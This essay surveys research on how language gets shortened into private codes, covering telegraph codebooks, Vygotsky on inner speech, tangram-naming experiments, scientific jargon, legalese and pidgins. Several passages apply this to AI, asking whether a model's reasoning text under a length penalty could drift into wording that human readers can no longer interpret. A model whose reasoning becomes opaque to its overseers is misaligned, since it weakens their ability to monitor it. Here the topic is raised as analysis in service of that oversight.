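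Telegraph administrations decided what counted as a word, and code-makers adapted to their decisions. According to the history in *Codes*, the international conferences required code messages to use real words until 1903. They issued a list of admissible words, whose last edition had more than 1.25 million entries in four volumes. The London conference of 1903 then allowed a code word to be any group of up to ten letters that was pronounceable in one of eight languages, including Latin.

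The new rule made artificial words worthwhile. A code-maker who alternates consonants and vowels, as in "hotel", can form

21 × 5 × 21 × 5 × 21 = 231,525

five-letter groups, many more than there are ordinary English words of that length. Two such groups fit within ten letters. If a new edition of the merchant's book replaced "hyacinth" with "hudok" and "lantern" with "lamir", the merchant could join them as "hudoklamir" and pay for one word instead of two. Harris would split the word in half and look up each part.

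Businesses pressed for still looser rules. *Telegraphic Codes*, a newspaper report of 1908, says that the London Chamber of Commerce urged the upcoming Lisbon conference to also allow unpronounceable groups of up to ten letters. The administrations also revised the limits on length. *Code Telegrams*, a New Zealand newspaper report of 1929, announced new regulations on five-letter and ten-letter code words after a 1928 conference in Brussels. In 1932 a conference in Madrid voted to replace the ten-letter code with a five-letter one, over British and American opposition. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Five-Letter System* (1932) reported that Britain had accepted the change by December. The change, which the paper expected to take effect in January 1934, would make "Hudoklamir" count as two words again.

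Over about thirty years, the text of a coded telegram could change from odd English to strings that belonged to no language, and from paired groups back to single ones, while the messages behind it stayed the same. These changes followed changes in the unit of charge, and recipients could understand the telegrams as easily as before because they had the new code book. The same reasoning suggests that a model under a length penalty on tokens would reuse existing words rather than invent new ones. An invented word such as "hudok" would probably take several tokens, whereas an existing one-token word could take on a new meaning without adding any. Like a code-maker before 1903, the model has a large official vocabulary and no advantage in going outside it.

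The risk of undetected errors also limits how compact a code can usefully be. If every five-letter group has a meaning, one wrong letter turns a valid message into a different valid message, and the recipient has no way to notice. A code-maker can prevent this by requiring any two groups in the book to differ in at least two letters, so that a single wrong letter produces a group that is not in the book. This reduces the number of usable groups from 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) to at most 26⁴ (about 457,000), because no two groups can share their first four letters. Bellovin lists error detection and correction together with economy as the main purposes of telegraph codes, so even people who were paying by the word chose to give up some of the saving.

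A code can make a message unreadable to outsiders without making it shorter. Chinese telegrams, as described in Language Log's *Chinese Telegraph Code (CTC)*, were sent as four-digit numbers, one for each character. The sender converted the text into digits, and the recipient converted it back. A telegram from 1978 still shows the decoded characters in blue handwriting. The code was used because the equipment could not send characters. A coded telegram had as many groups of digits as the text had characters, but it was unreadable without the codebook.

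### Abbreviations without a single codebook

Plenty of shortened writing falls between a published code and a private note. Doctors use "MS" for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) and morphine sulphate, and readers can't tell from a general list which one a particular note means. They can usually tell from the ward, because "MS" nearly always means multiple sclerosis in neurology and mitral stenosis in cardiology. The abbreviation becomes dangerous when a note travels with a patient to another ward, where the new reader is also confident of the meaning and may not realise that the writer meant something else.

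Handwriting adds errors that medical knowledge can't prevent. A handwritten "U" for "units" can look like a zero, so that 10 units of insulin is read as 100. The full word "units" is only four letters longer and is hard to mistake for a digit. The abbreviation removes the redundancy of ordinary spelling, which lets a reader recognize "informtion" as "information".

Stenographers' shorthand is often easier to recover than medical abbreviation, although it looks more private. Samuel Pepys kept his diary of the 1660s in a shorthand system that Thomas Shelton had published in a manual. John Smith, a Cambridge student, began transcribing the diary in 1819 and worked on it for about three years, apparently without knowing that Pepys's own library contained the manual. The key had survived for a century and a half because it had been published. An outsider can recover only part of a student's lecture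 notes. Dropped articles and subjects follow the usual rules, and arrows or "w/" for "with" are widely known, but an initial that stands for a topic the lecturer mentioned that morning is clear only to someone who was there.

### Speech addressed to oneself

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that the structure of language changes when people speak only to themselves. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he argues that thought and speech begin separately in a child and that the connection between them develops over time. Children first talk to others, then aloud to themselves while they play or solve problems, and finally to themselves silently. Their speech becomes more condensed as it turns into inner speech.

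The main change is that the subject disappears and the predicate, the part that says something about the subject, remains. Vygotsky compares this to people waiting at a stop for the same tram. When it appears, someone says "Coming" or just gives its letter, rather than "The tram we have been waiting for is coming." In inner speech the subject can always be left out, because a thinker always knows what the thought is about. Vygotsky's more extreme example comes from *Anna Karenina*, in which Levin and Kitty write each other whole sentences using only the first letter of each word. They understand each other because each already knows what the other is likely to say.

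Woolf also left out known subjects, but she followed rules of omission that strangers share. Vygotsky's second change is closer to private shorthand. He distinguishes a word's stable dictionary meaning from its sense, which includes everything the word brings to mind for a person in a situation, and he holds that sense dominates in inner speech. One word can then stand for a whole train of associations. Restoring the grammar around the word would not help an outsider, because the grammar never expressed those associations.

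Vygotsky drew support from the way children talk aloud to themselves, which he thought became harder for others to follow as the children grew older. This is indirect evidence about silent speech, which nobody can transcribe. Experimenters have studied an easier version of the question by asking people to write a message to themselves and then giving it to someone else.

### Describing for oneself and for others

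*Referential Communication* (Asher, 1978) describes an early experiment of this kind, which Robert Krauss, P. S. Vivekananthan and Sidney Weinheimer ran in 1968. Adults saw colour chips one at a time and named each one. Half expected to use these names later to find the chips themselves, and half expected another person to do so. Those who wrote for another person used more words, and more common ones. When new participants tried to pick out the chips, they did better with the names written for another person.

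Susan Fussell and Krauss repeated the comparison in 1989 with abstract shapes, which have no standard names. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* (Rogers, Fay and Maybery, 2013) reports that descriptions for another person were again longer, and that strangers identified the shapes from them more accurately. Descriptions for oneself were more idiosyncratic. A companion study compared descriptions written for a friend with those written for a stranger, and found that friends did better than strangers with messages meant for them. The friends evidently relied partly on what they knew about the writer.

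Rogers and colleagues then measured the difference in length with a larger group. They asked 100 students to describe 18 abstract shapes in writing. Four groups of 25 wrote either for themselves alone or for one, four or nine other people. Each student described the full set four times and received no replies from readers.

People used fewer words when writing for themselves than for others, by at least 0.89 standard deviations in each of the three comparisons. If lengths are roughly normally distributed, about four in five people writing for someone else used more words than the average person writing for themselves. The number of other readers made no detectable difference. Writers seem to have considered only whether the reader was someone else, not how varied a group of readers might be.

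Descriptions also became shorter from one round to the next in every condition, at about the same rate. This is a problem for premise 2 of the argument from shortening, which says that the intended reader limits how short a text can get. People writing for strangers may have had a reasonable idea of what a stranger needs, but they shortened their descriptions without any reader telling them whether the shorter versions still worked.

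In a second experiment, the readers sat in the same room as the writers and could reply through a text chat. The writers' opening descriptions averaged 13.8, 12.0 and 10.2 words for groups of two, three and five, differences small enough to be chance. Unexpectedly, these openings were shorter than the descriptions students had written for absent readers, and about as short as those they had written for themselves. Rogers and colleagues suggest that writers who can expect questions start with something brief and clarify it if necessary. A short first message can therefore be a reasonable risk when the reader can ask questions, but someone who later reads the same message in a file has nobody to ask.

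People explain more to someone they take for an outsider, even if their only evidence is an accent. Asher describes an experiment by Kingsbury in which someone asked passers-by in Boston for directions, sometimes with a local accent and sometimes with a visitor's. The passers-by gave fuller directions when they heard the visitor's accent.

The self-directed descriptions are shorter than the others, and their wording is more personal. Their length alone probably does not explain the strangers' errors. Participants in Rogers and colleagues' studies called one shape an "ice skater", a "ballerina", a "T man" and a "piranha fish", which are almost equally short. A stranger might well find the shape from "ballerina", but "piranha fish" depends on having seen it from one unusual angle, and adding "the" or "it looks like a" would not supply that angle. Private shorthand like this makes a description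 opaque in a way that missing articles do not.

### How long authors keep the key

A private note is useful only while its author can still understand it. Asher's review includes a 1966 experiment in which children aged four and five described unfamiliar shapes so badly that other children could not identify them. Another group of children received their own descriptions back shortly after giving them and chose the right shapes. The descriptions seemed to have a private meaning that the child who gave them could understand.

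Alternatively, the children may simply have remembered which words they had said about which shape, in which case almost any sound would have worked as well. Asher and Oden tested this in 1976 by having children give a one-word clue to the target word in each of a set of word pairs. For "ocean" and "river", with "river" as the target, "flows" might be a good clue and "blue" a poor one. Some children received their clues back immediately and others after two weeks. For half of the pairs they received no clue, to show how much they remembered without one.

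Children tested immediately could identify the targets from memory alone, so their success with the clues was no evidence of what the clues meant. After two weeks the effect of memory had faded, and children got little from their own clues unless the clues also made sense to an adult.

The finding concerns young children and a single interval, so it doesn't show how quickly an adult's notes become unreadable. It does distinguish notes that contain their meaning in an unusual form from notes that only prompt a memory stored elsewhere, though the two look alike when written. The merchant's "Mon unless H" is mostly a prompt, so a merchant who has forgotten the sale will have to work out what it means, as any other reader would.

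A Transformer has no separate memory of having written something. How it continues a text depends on its trained parameters and the text so far, including the problem it was given. A second copy of the same model that receives the same text will therefore be in essentially the same state as the copy that wrote it. If strange wording in reasoning text carries information that the model uses, what the model needs to interpret it must be in the parameters, and will not fade after two weeks. Such wording would be closer to a telegraph code than to the merchant's diary line, except that the model would have learned the code in training, without two parties agreeing on it, and nobody has a list of what the code words mean.

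## How conversation partners and professions shorten their language

People who often talk about the same things develop codes without listing them. Two friends may say "the usual place" for years and never define it. The phrase relies on common ground, which is what two people know they both know. It is not enough for each to know it separately. Suppose two colleagues have each read a notice moving Thursday's meeting to Friday, but neither knows the other has. If one writes "see you at the meeting", the other can't be sure which day the writer means.

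Clark and Murphy (1982) point out in *Audience design in meaning and reference* that speakers design what they say for particular listeners and do not expect just anyone to understand it. Clark and Brennan (1991) write in *Grounding in communication* that conversation partners move on once both believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

A convention is a way of speaking that works because each party expects the other to follow it, even though a different way would have worked just as well. English speakers share a convention about what "dog" means, and the two friends share one about "the usual place". Experimenters can watch small conventions, like the one between the friends, form from scratch.

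### A description that shrinks

In 1964 Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had people refer to the same unfamiliar figures many times, and found that the phrases grew shorter with use. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran the version that many later studies copy. Two students sat with a screen between them, each with the same 12 tangrams, black paper shapes that vaguely resemble people or animals. One student, the director, described the figures in a set order so that the other, the matcher, could arrange an identical set the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs each did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

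Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in round 1 and 8 in round 6, with the steepest drop between the first two rounds. Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures. One director described the same figure as follows.

| Round | Description of the figure | Words in the whole utterance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" | 20 |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" | 12 |
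| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" | 11 |
| 4 | "the ice skater" | 6 |
| 5 | "the ice skater" | 6 |
| 6 | "the ice skater" | 3 |

The director first dropped the detail about where the arms point, then stopped mentioning the arms, and turned "person ice skating" into a noun. In round 2 the director invited the matcher to object by using a rising tone. She didn't object, so from then on both had reason to think the name would work.

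The fall from 41 words to 8 overstates how much the names shrank, because the count includes everything the director said about a figure. Directors corrected themselves 85 times in round 1 and 6 times in round 6. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in round 1 and 3% in round 6. Much of the early talk was false starts and second attempts, which a pair no longer needs once it settles on a name.

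Directors might also have said less because fewer figures remained to confuse. In round 1, descriptions got 4.6 words shorter from each position to the next, but by round 6 the drop was only 0.4 words. Part of that difference arises because descriptions were already short by round 6, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also argue that a name both partners have accepted no longer depends on which other figures are left. General practice does not fully explain the gains either. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 163 pairs chose figures faster as the game went on, and they sped up more for figures they had discussed repeatedly than for control figures.

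It is less clear whether people shorten their language only when the listener can reply. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that people in the 1964 experiment shortened their phrases only if their listeners could speak in return. But the students who wrote descriptions for Rogers and colleagues shortened them without any replies. Replies may affect whether the listener understands the short form more than whether people shorten at all.

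A name agreed with one partner does not automatically carry over to the next. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, describe a pair that used 54 words for a figure in round 1, 11 in round 3 and 4 in round 6. When directors in such experiments face a new partner, they go back to longer descriptions.

### Learning what a partner will understand

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain both the shrinking and the return to longer descriptions with one model. A speaker in the model has beliefs about what people in general understand by a word, Θ, and about what the current partner understands by it, φ. The history with that partner, D, updates both:

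P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) · P(φ | Θ) · P(Θ)

Suppose a director thinks that half of all people readily see the figure as an ice skater and would pick it 90% of the time on hearing "the ice skater", while the other half would pick it only 30% of the time. The name alone would work with a stranger 60% of the time, so the director adds a few words about the arms. If the partner chooses correctly, the probability that they belong to the first half rises from 50% to 75%, and the name's expected success rate also rises to 75%. That rate reaches 84% after two correct choices and 88% after three, and at some point the extra words are no longer worth saying. This example ignores the help the partner got from the extra words.

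The director starts again from close to 60% with a new partner, because one person understanding the name is weak evidence that others will. If partner after partner understands it, the director comes to expect that people in general will too, and can use the name with strangers. This is how a private convention can become an ordinary word, as "bus" did.

The model provides a mechanism for premise 2 of the argument from shortening. People shorten their language as they get more evidence that they are being understood, and they lengthen it again when they lose that evidence.

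### What overhearers lose

In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark added a third person to the task. While a director told a matcher how to arrange 12 figures, an overhearer tried to arrange them too. All three began as strangers with the same background knowledge. The overhearers heard every word but were less accurate than the matchers, which suggests that understanding involves more than decoding words.

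Schober and Clark's explanation is that a director and matcher work on a description only until the matcher understands it. An overhearer who sees the figure differently can't ask about it, and the conversation moves on. Overhearers who missed the first two rounds did worse than those who listened from the start, since they had also missed how the pair chose the names.

A person reading a model's reasoning text is in a similar position. The reader may have every word from the beginning but could not interrupt. If the model learned its habits of wording in training, the reader is more like the latecomer, because the transcript does not include that history.

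Outsiders can still understand much of this shortened language. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed 60 newcomers single transcripts from other people's games, out of context, and asked them which of 12 figures was being described. They chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing. Descriptions from the last round tended to be harder to understand than those from the first, but the difference was small and uncertain. The difference was clearer in a second experiment, where the odds of a correct choice were about a third lower for last-round descriptions.

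A description's length had no detectable effect on success in the first experiment and only a slight effect in the second. Its resemblance to other groups' descriptions predicted success far better. Boyce and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but the result is what the model of Hawkins and colleagues implies. For example, "ice skater" is short and stays close to what the words mean to everyone. In a 1987 experiment by Clark and Edward Schaefer, even pairs who tried to hide their meaning from an overhearer often failed.

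Boyce and colleagues then picked out ten games with especially private names. Newcomers who read a whole game in its original order had about twice the odds of choosing correctly as those who read it in shuffled order. The original players had about four times the odds of the newcomers who read in order, though the players may also have tried harder. Reading a complete record in order therefore makes up for some of what an outsider lacks, but not all of it.

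### Whether language models shorten with a partner

Pairs of language models have mostly failed to shorten their descriptions in this task. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, had pairs match photographs of 12 baskets over four rounds. Human pairs used about 75 fewer words with each round and became more accurate. Pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had instructions to be concise, but they showed no reliable change in length, and their accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points a round. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports a similar contrast in the labels that partners come to share. Human pairs' labels, such as "the batman", were mostly one to four tokens long, while some of the models' labels were more than 30.

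The instructions matter a great deal. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, compared a prompt that asked for informative but concise messages with one that explicitly ordered shorter descriptions from round to round. Under the first prompt, GPT-5.5, the latest model at the time, averaged 710 words a round. Under the second, it described all 12 baskets in 59 words in the first round and 33 in the fifth, or fewer than three words per basket, with 97.5% accuracy. Its labels included "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". The prompts also differed in other ways, so the order to shorten may not explain the whole difference. But the models could evidently use short names, and a growing shared history did not by itself lead them to do so.

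Training can also teach models to shorten their language. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker model describe one of four images to a listener model over 20 turns. At each turn the speaker produced four descriptions, and the listener guessed the image from each one. Training then made the shortest successful description more likely and the longer or unsuccessful ones less likely.

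With human listeners, the trained speaker model shortened its messages over a game by 41% for photographs, while success rose by about 15%, and by 29% for tangrams. Much like people, it dropped function words such as prepositions and determiners first. When the researchers rewarded only success, messages grew 7% longer over the game. Rewarding only brevity produced short messages, but a listener model did little better than guess. Similarly, in the alien-naming game of Kanwal and colleagues, people developed an efficient code only when they were under pressure to be both fast and accurate.

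People understood the shorter messages and responded to them faster. The messages probably stayed clear because training changed only the speaker. The listener was fixed and had learned from captions written by people, so a private code would have failed. This is good evidence that a reward for brevity need not make text opaque when the reader in training understands words as people do. It does not show what happens when the model that writes the text is also its only reader and training changes both roles at once.

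In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) instead trained models on how people refer back to things in natural conversations, and the models' messages became shorter. A model can therefore also learn to shorten its messages by imitating people.

### From a shared label to professional jargon

Larger groups develop labels in the same way. Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, put 465 people into 93 teams of five. Each member had a set of tangrams, and the team had to find the one figure they all held. In the first trial, a typical team exchanged 104 messages of about eight words each and took nine minutes. By the tenth, it exchanged 41 messages of four or five words each and took less than two minutes. The share of nouns, verbs and adjectives rose from about half of all words to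 three-quarters. An early message read "rabbit looking ears on top of a square head", and a late one read "priest, swimmer, kneeler, bunny, sitter". The median team completed only ten trials, so figures for later trials come from the teams that got furthest.

Professions do this over decades, and new members learn the labels without having seen them form. The simplest method is to name a recurring concept. "The temperature at which a liquid turns to gas" takes nine words and "the boiling point" takes three. If a definition costs d words, the full description m words and the name n words, a writer who uses the name k times saves words when

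k × (m − n) > d

The definition "The boiling point is the temperature at which a liquid turns to gas" has 13 words, so introducing the name makes the text shorter overall only from the third use. A writer whose readers already know the term can leave out the definition and save words from the first use. Outsiders then lose the meaning because the text no longer defines the term.

Writers also pack clauses into noun phrases. "Heart rate monitor alarm limit" says in five words what "the limit at which the alarm sounds on the device that monitors how fast the heart beats" says in 17. The short version leaves out how the nouns are related. An air pump moves air, an air rifle uses air to fire, and an air ticket is for travelling by air, but the phrases don't mark the difference. Douglas Biber and Bethany Gray showed in *Challenging stereotypes about academic writing* (2010) that academic prose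 gets its density mainly from such phrases, while conversation has more subordinate clauses. They concluded that academic writing, contrary to its reputation, is often less explicit than speech because expert readers have to supply the missing relations.

In *Toward an optimal code for communication* (2019), Stefania Degaetano-Ortlieb and Elke Teich traced changes in scientific writing through publications of the Royal Society of London from the mid-seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. They measured surprisal with language models fitted to successive periods. Scientific vocabulary expanded as fields specialised, while writers converged on a narrower set of grammatical patterns. Predictable grammar left readers with more attention for unfamiliar terms. This made scientific writing an efficient code, but only for specialists who had learned both the terms and the patterns.

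Acronyms shorten terms that are already names. Writing "magnetic resonance imaging (MRI)" adds one word, and each later "MRI" saves two, so the writer comes out ahead from the first reuse, but the reader has to remember what the letters stand for. Adrian Barnett and Zoe Doubleday counted acronyms in more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts for *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* (2020). In titles, acronyms rose from 0.7 per 100 words in 1950 to 2.4 in 2019, and in abstracts from 0.4 per 100 words in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019. Of more than a million different acronyms, 79% appeared fewer than ten times. A reader who learns "DNA" can use it for life, but will probably not see most other acronyms again, much as a name that two people invent for a tangram is of little use outside their conversation.

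Pontus Plavén-Sigray and colleagues found a related trend in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (2017), which covers 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015. One of their measures was the Flesch score, which is lower for harder text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The share of abstracts scoring below zero, which is hard even for graduates to read, rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015. The readability formula measures length, not shared knowledge. Reagans and colleagues describe an American football call, "Tom and Jerry", in which each name stands for part of a play. The call scores 91, which counts as very easy, but it has no useful meaning to anyone outside the team.

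Plavén-Sigray and colleagues attribute part of the decline to general scientific jargon, words such as "moreover", "robust" and "underlying" that scientists in every field use. These words have little to do with technical concepts. "Moreover", for example, is no shorter than "also" and doesn't refer to anything specialists need a term for.

### Legal language

Law is a harder case for the idea that professions make their language difficult by making it efficient. Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson compared contracts with nine other genres in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022). Contracts had far more rare words, passives and centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt another clause partway through. Here is an invented example:

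- "The tenant, if the landlord, having received notice of the defect, fails to repair it, may withhold rent."
- "If the landlord receives notice of the defect and fails to repair it, the tenant may withhold rent."

Both sentences have 18 words, so the embedding saves the writer no words. In the first, the reader has to keep "tenant" in mind for 13 words before reaching "may". In the team's experiments, people remembered and understood less of passages with the features typical of contracts, and centre-embedding hurt recall more than the other features did. Explaining the legal terms would not have removed that difficulty.

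*Even lawyers do not like legalese* (Martínez and colleagues, 2023) found that even lawyers remembered and understood less of contracts written in legalese than of simplified versions with the same content. They rated the simplified contracts as equally enforceable and better in overall quality. These results make it unlikely that lawyers keep the style because it helps them communicate with each other or because they believe a contract needs it.

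Another possibility is that drafters keep adding conditions to old documents, each in the middle of an existing sentence. *Even laypeople use legalese* (2024), by the same three researchers, compared this with the "magic spell hypothesis", which holds that unusual syntax marks a text as law, much as rhymes and archaic words mark a text as a spell. They asked people without legal training to write laws against crimes such as burglary and drunk driving, and to write stories about the same crimes. Participants centre-embedded clauses in the laws and wrote the stories in plainer English. Making some of them add information to a finished draft made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, people again wrote convoluted laws, but they wrote plain explanations of those laws for foreign visitors.

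These writers shared no professional knowledge with anyone, so common ground can't explain their style. Martínez and colleagues conclude that the syntax signals authority. The experiments don't establish how much the participants wanted to sound authoritative and how much they were reproducing the way laws usually look. The distinction matters for language models because they learn partly from legal and academic prose, and could reproduce a difficult style without any pressure to save words or motive to impress.

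### Telling shared knowledge from signalling

A text can therefore be opaque because it relies on knowledge its intended readers share, or because its form signals authority or membership. Its length doesn't show which cause applies, but comparing how well experts do with the original and with a plain version of the same content can. If they do better with the original, the difficult wording helps them. For example, a trauma surgeon who says "type and cross" gets a blood test started faster than one who explains it. Lawyers did worse with the original legal wording, which points to signalling or habit.

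Researchers can also test this by teaching an outsider the terms. A glossary would explain "Tom and Jerry", but it wouldn't bring "the tenant" any closer to its verb. Another test is to keep the content fixed and change the occasion, as Martínez and colleagues did. Writers who rely on shared knowledge should write more plainly for a reader who lacks it, while those who are signalling authority should do so when the text needs none, even if the reader is the same.

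Many expressions, such as acronyms, save words and also show that the user belongs. Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky separated these motives in *Compensatory conspicuous communication* (2020) by looking at the writer's status. Among 64,000 dissertations, those from lower-status universities had more jargon in their titles. In experiments, people given lower status used more jargon because they worried more about how the audience would judge them and less about being clear. Efficiency alone would not predict that result, since lower-status writers gain no more from saving a word than higher-status writers do.

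## Pidgins, community size and secret languages

The tangram players, surgeons and football teams all started with a common language and shortened it as they learned what the others knew. People who have no common language but need to trade or work together for long enough may instead develop a pidgin, a language that has a small vocabulary and little grammar and is nobody's mother tongue.

### How Tok Pisin began

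Tok Pisin, now an official language of Papua New Guinea, started as a pidgin. In the second half of the nineteenth century, planters in Queensland and Samoa recruited workers from many Melanesian islands. The workers, who spoke dozens of languages, picked up scraps of English from ships' crews and overseers and came to use them with one another. Those who went home took this speech with them. In New Guinea it settled into a language with its own rules and took in words from German and local languages.

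Early Tok Pisin had a few hundred words, and speakers filled gaps in the vocabulary by describing what they meant. Tok Pisin has only *go* where English has "go", "goes", "went" and "gone", and speakers add a separate word if the time matters, as in *baimbai mi go* ("by and by I go") for "I will go". Nouns have no plural ending. One preposition, *long*, covers "in", "at", "to", "from" and several others, while *bilong* links a thing to its owner or purpose.

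| English | Tok Pisin | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| hair | gras bilong het | grass of head |
| beard | gras bilong fes | grass of face |
| knee | skru bilong lek | screw of leg |
| sweat | wara bilong skin | water of skin |

Each phrase takes three words where English needs one, so a telegraph company would have charged three times as much to send it. But people have fewer words to learn. A worker who knew *gras*, *bilong*, *het* and *fes* could produce the first two phrases without having heard them, and a listener who knew the same four words had a good chance of understanding them. A telegraph codebook does the reverse, shortening the message but giving both parties far more to look up.

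Newcomers can't fully understand a pidgin without learning it. An English speaker has to learn that in Tok Pisin *gras* includes hair and *mi no save* means "I don't know". But there is little to learn, and speakers have good reason to let newcomers learn it. Some parts of Tok Pisin are also more complex than English. *Yumi* means "we, including you" and *mipela* means "we, but not you", a distinction that many Melanesian languages make and that English speakers leave to context.

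Some of the long forms shrank once people used the language more. In the towns, couples from different language groups spoke Tok Pisin at home, and their children learned it as a first language. Linguists call a pidgin with a community of native speakers a creole, although many hesitate to call Tok Pisin one because most of its speakers still learned another language first. In the 1970s Gillian Sankoff and Suzanne Laberge described how *baimbai* had become *bai*, which children who were native speakers often reduced to one weak syllable. The form had become frequent and predictable, and speakers shortened it, as Zipf's law of abbreviation predicts.

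### Talking to insiders and to strangers

Wray and Grace (2005), in *The consequences of talking to strangers*, distinguish esoteric communication, between people who share a culture and much of their knowledge, from exoteric communication, between people who don't. They developed the distinction from the linguist William Thurston's work on the languages of north-western New Britain, an island off New Guinea.

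Insiders can leave much unsaid and rely on fixed formulas. Since few adults join the group, nearly everyone learns the language in infancy, and features that are hard for adults survive. These include irregular forms, awkward sound combinations and idioms whose meaning can't be worked out from their words. An English speaker can pick out "child" and a plural ending in "children", for instance, but no active rule supplies that ending, so a learner has to memorise the whole word.

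A speaker talking to strangers can't count on shared knowledge, so they have to give the strangers a way to work out the meaning. Wray and Grace think this is a main reason people nearly always build new terms from smaller parts that already mean something. Adults who learn the language also push it towards regular forms, and native speakers may simplify what they say to help them.

People use most large languages with both outsiders and insiders. The same English speaker can write a plain notice for the public and send a spouse a three-word message that would puzzle anyone else. Other people use one language only with outsiders and another at home. Wray and Grace suggest that such a lingua franca may help the home language stay difficult, because outsiders no longer need to learn it. Tok Pisin may well have had this effect in parts of New Guinea.

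They also take from the anthropologist Paul Kay the idea that growing societies need more "autonomous" speech, which listeners can understand without knowing the context. As trades specialise, people have less knowledge in common and have to explain more. But specialisation also gives experts terms that they can leave unexplained when they don't want to be understood.

Wray and Grace claim that insiders leave more unsaid and that insiders' languages develop more difficult grammar. These claims need separate tests. The experiments with conversation partners support the first claim, but surveys of the world's languages can test only the one about grammar.

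### Counting across languages

The best-known survey, Lupyan and Dale's *Language Structure Is Partly Determined by Social Structure* (2010), compared 2,236 languages on 28 features. Most of the features involve inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark things like tense or number. A Russian speaker who has drunk all the tea says *vypil*, with a prefix that marks the action as complete, while an English speaker uses a separate word and says "finished drinking".

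The number of speakers predicted 26 of the 28 features, and 23 of these results held after Lupyan and Dale controlled for language family. Languages with more speakers tended to have fewer inflections and to use separate words instead. The data were patchy, with a median of 218 languages for each feature. Lupyan and Dale proposed that adults find inflections hard to learn, so a language that spreads to many adult learners gradually loses its inflections.

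If this is right, it supports the claim about grammar but is hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders say less. Small languages often require speakers to say more. Yagua, a language of Peru, has five past-tense endings, and speakers must choose one according to whether something happened a few hours ago, the day before, some weeks ago or earlier still. English speakers can leave this out. Lupyan and Dale also compared translations of one document into 103 languages and found that those with fewer speakers were more redundant (r = −0.56). They measured redundancy by how far the text could be compressed, as *Language structure is influenced by the number of speakers* explains.

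An outsider who has mastered Yagua's endings therefore learns more from a past-tense sentence than from its usual English translation. The endings make the language hard to learn, but once learned they make meaning easier to recover, so this kind of opacity does not come from omitting information.

The correlation itself is now in serious doubt. Related languages inherit their grammar, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If one ancestral language had few inflections, and its 50 descendants happen to have many speakers, a survey will count 50 cases of what may be a single historical accident. Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*, used a detailed family tree and the distances between languages to correct for this. They scored 1,291 languages on two measures:

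- Fusion is the extent to which a language attaches grammatical markers to words instead of using separate ones.
- Informativity is the number of distinctions that the grammar forces speakers to make, such as the one between *yumi* and *mipela*.

Neither the fusion score nor the informativity score fell as the number of speakers rose. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of native speakers (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a rise of 0.07 standard deviations in fusion, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.12. This effect is very small and is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Shared ancestry accounted for 92% of the variation in fusion and 68% in informativity. Southern Sotho, with over 5.5 million native speakers and 7 million others, scores high on fusion, while East Taa, with 2,500 speakers, scores very low.

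Shcherbakova and colleagues also reanalysed Lupyan and Dale's own complexity scores. After correcting for ancestry and location, they found a negative but tiny relation between complexity and speaker numbers, at −0.02. It disappeared when they excluded languages with data on less than 35% of the features. Lupyan and Dale had accepted languages with data on about 10%.

A similar dispute concerns polysynthetic languages, which can express in one word what takes a whole sentence in English. *Macroevolutionary analysis of polysynthesis* (2025) reported that such languages are more likely to develop in small, isolated populations. Koplenig and Wolfer (2025), in *Statistical errors undermine claims about the evolution of polysynthetic languages*, found mistakes in that analysis. In their own models, polysynthesis was less likely in larger populations only when they ignored language family and region.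 When they accounted for family, it was more likely in larger populations.

Comparing varieties of a single language avoids much of the problem of ancestry. *Contact and complexity in English varieties* reports that varieties of English with more native speakers have fewer attached markers, as the hypothesis predicts. But varieties with a larger share of non-native speakers do not have fewer markers, and may have slightly more, though that estimate is very uncertain. *Language structure is influenced by the number of speakers* also found a link with the number of speakers but none with the share of non-native speakers. Both results count against adult learners as the explanation, even if community size matters.

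The evidence that large communities have simpler grammar is currently weak. A real effect could still be hard to detect because, as Shcherbakova and colleagues point out, wars, disease and migration can change a population much faster than its grammar adapts. Experiments are better for identifying causes.

### Groups of four and groups of eight

In *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had 144 Dutch-speaking adults invent languages in the laboratory, in 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. A session took about five hours. Players saw scenes of an unfamiliar shape moving across the screen and typed descriptions using only invented words. A partner then had to pick the scene from a set of eight. Players changed partners every round, so that everyone in a group met everyone else, and the number of scenes grew from 8 to 23.

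Every group began with unrelated labels for different scenes. Over 16 rounds, many groups developed a system for building labels from meaningful parts. One player in a group of eight ended up typing "wowo-ik", where "wowo" stood for the shape, "i" for up and "k" for right. Anyone who knew these parts and the names of the other shapes could describe a new scene without having learned a label for it.

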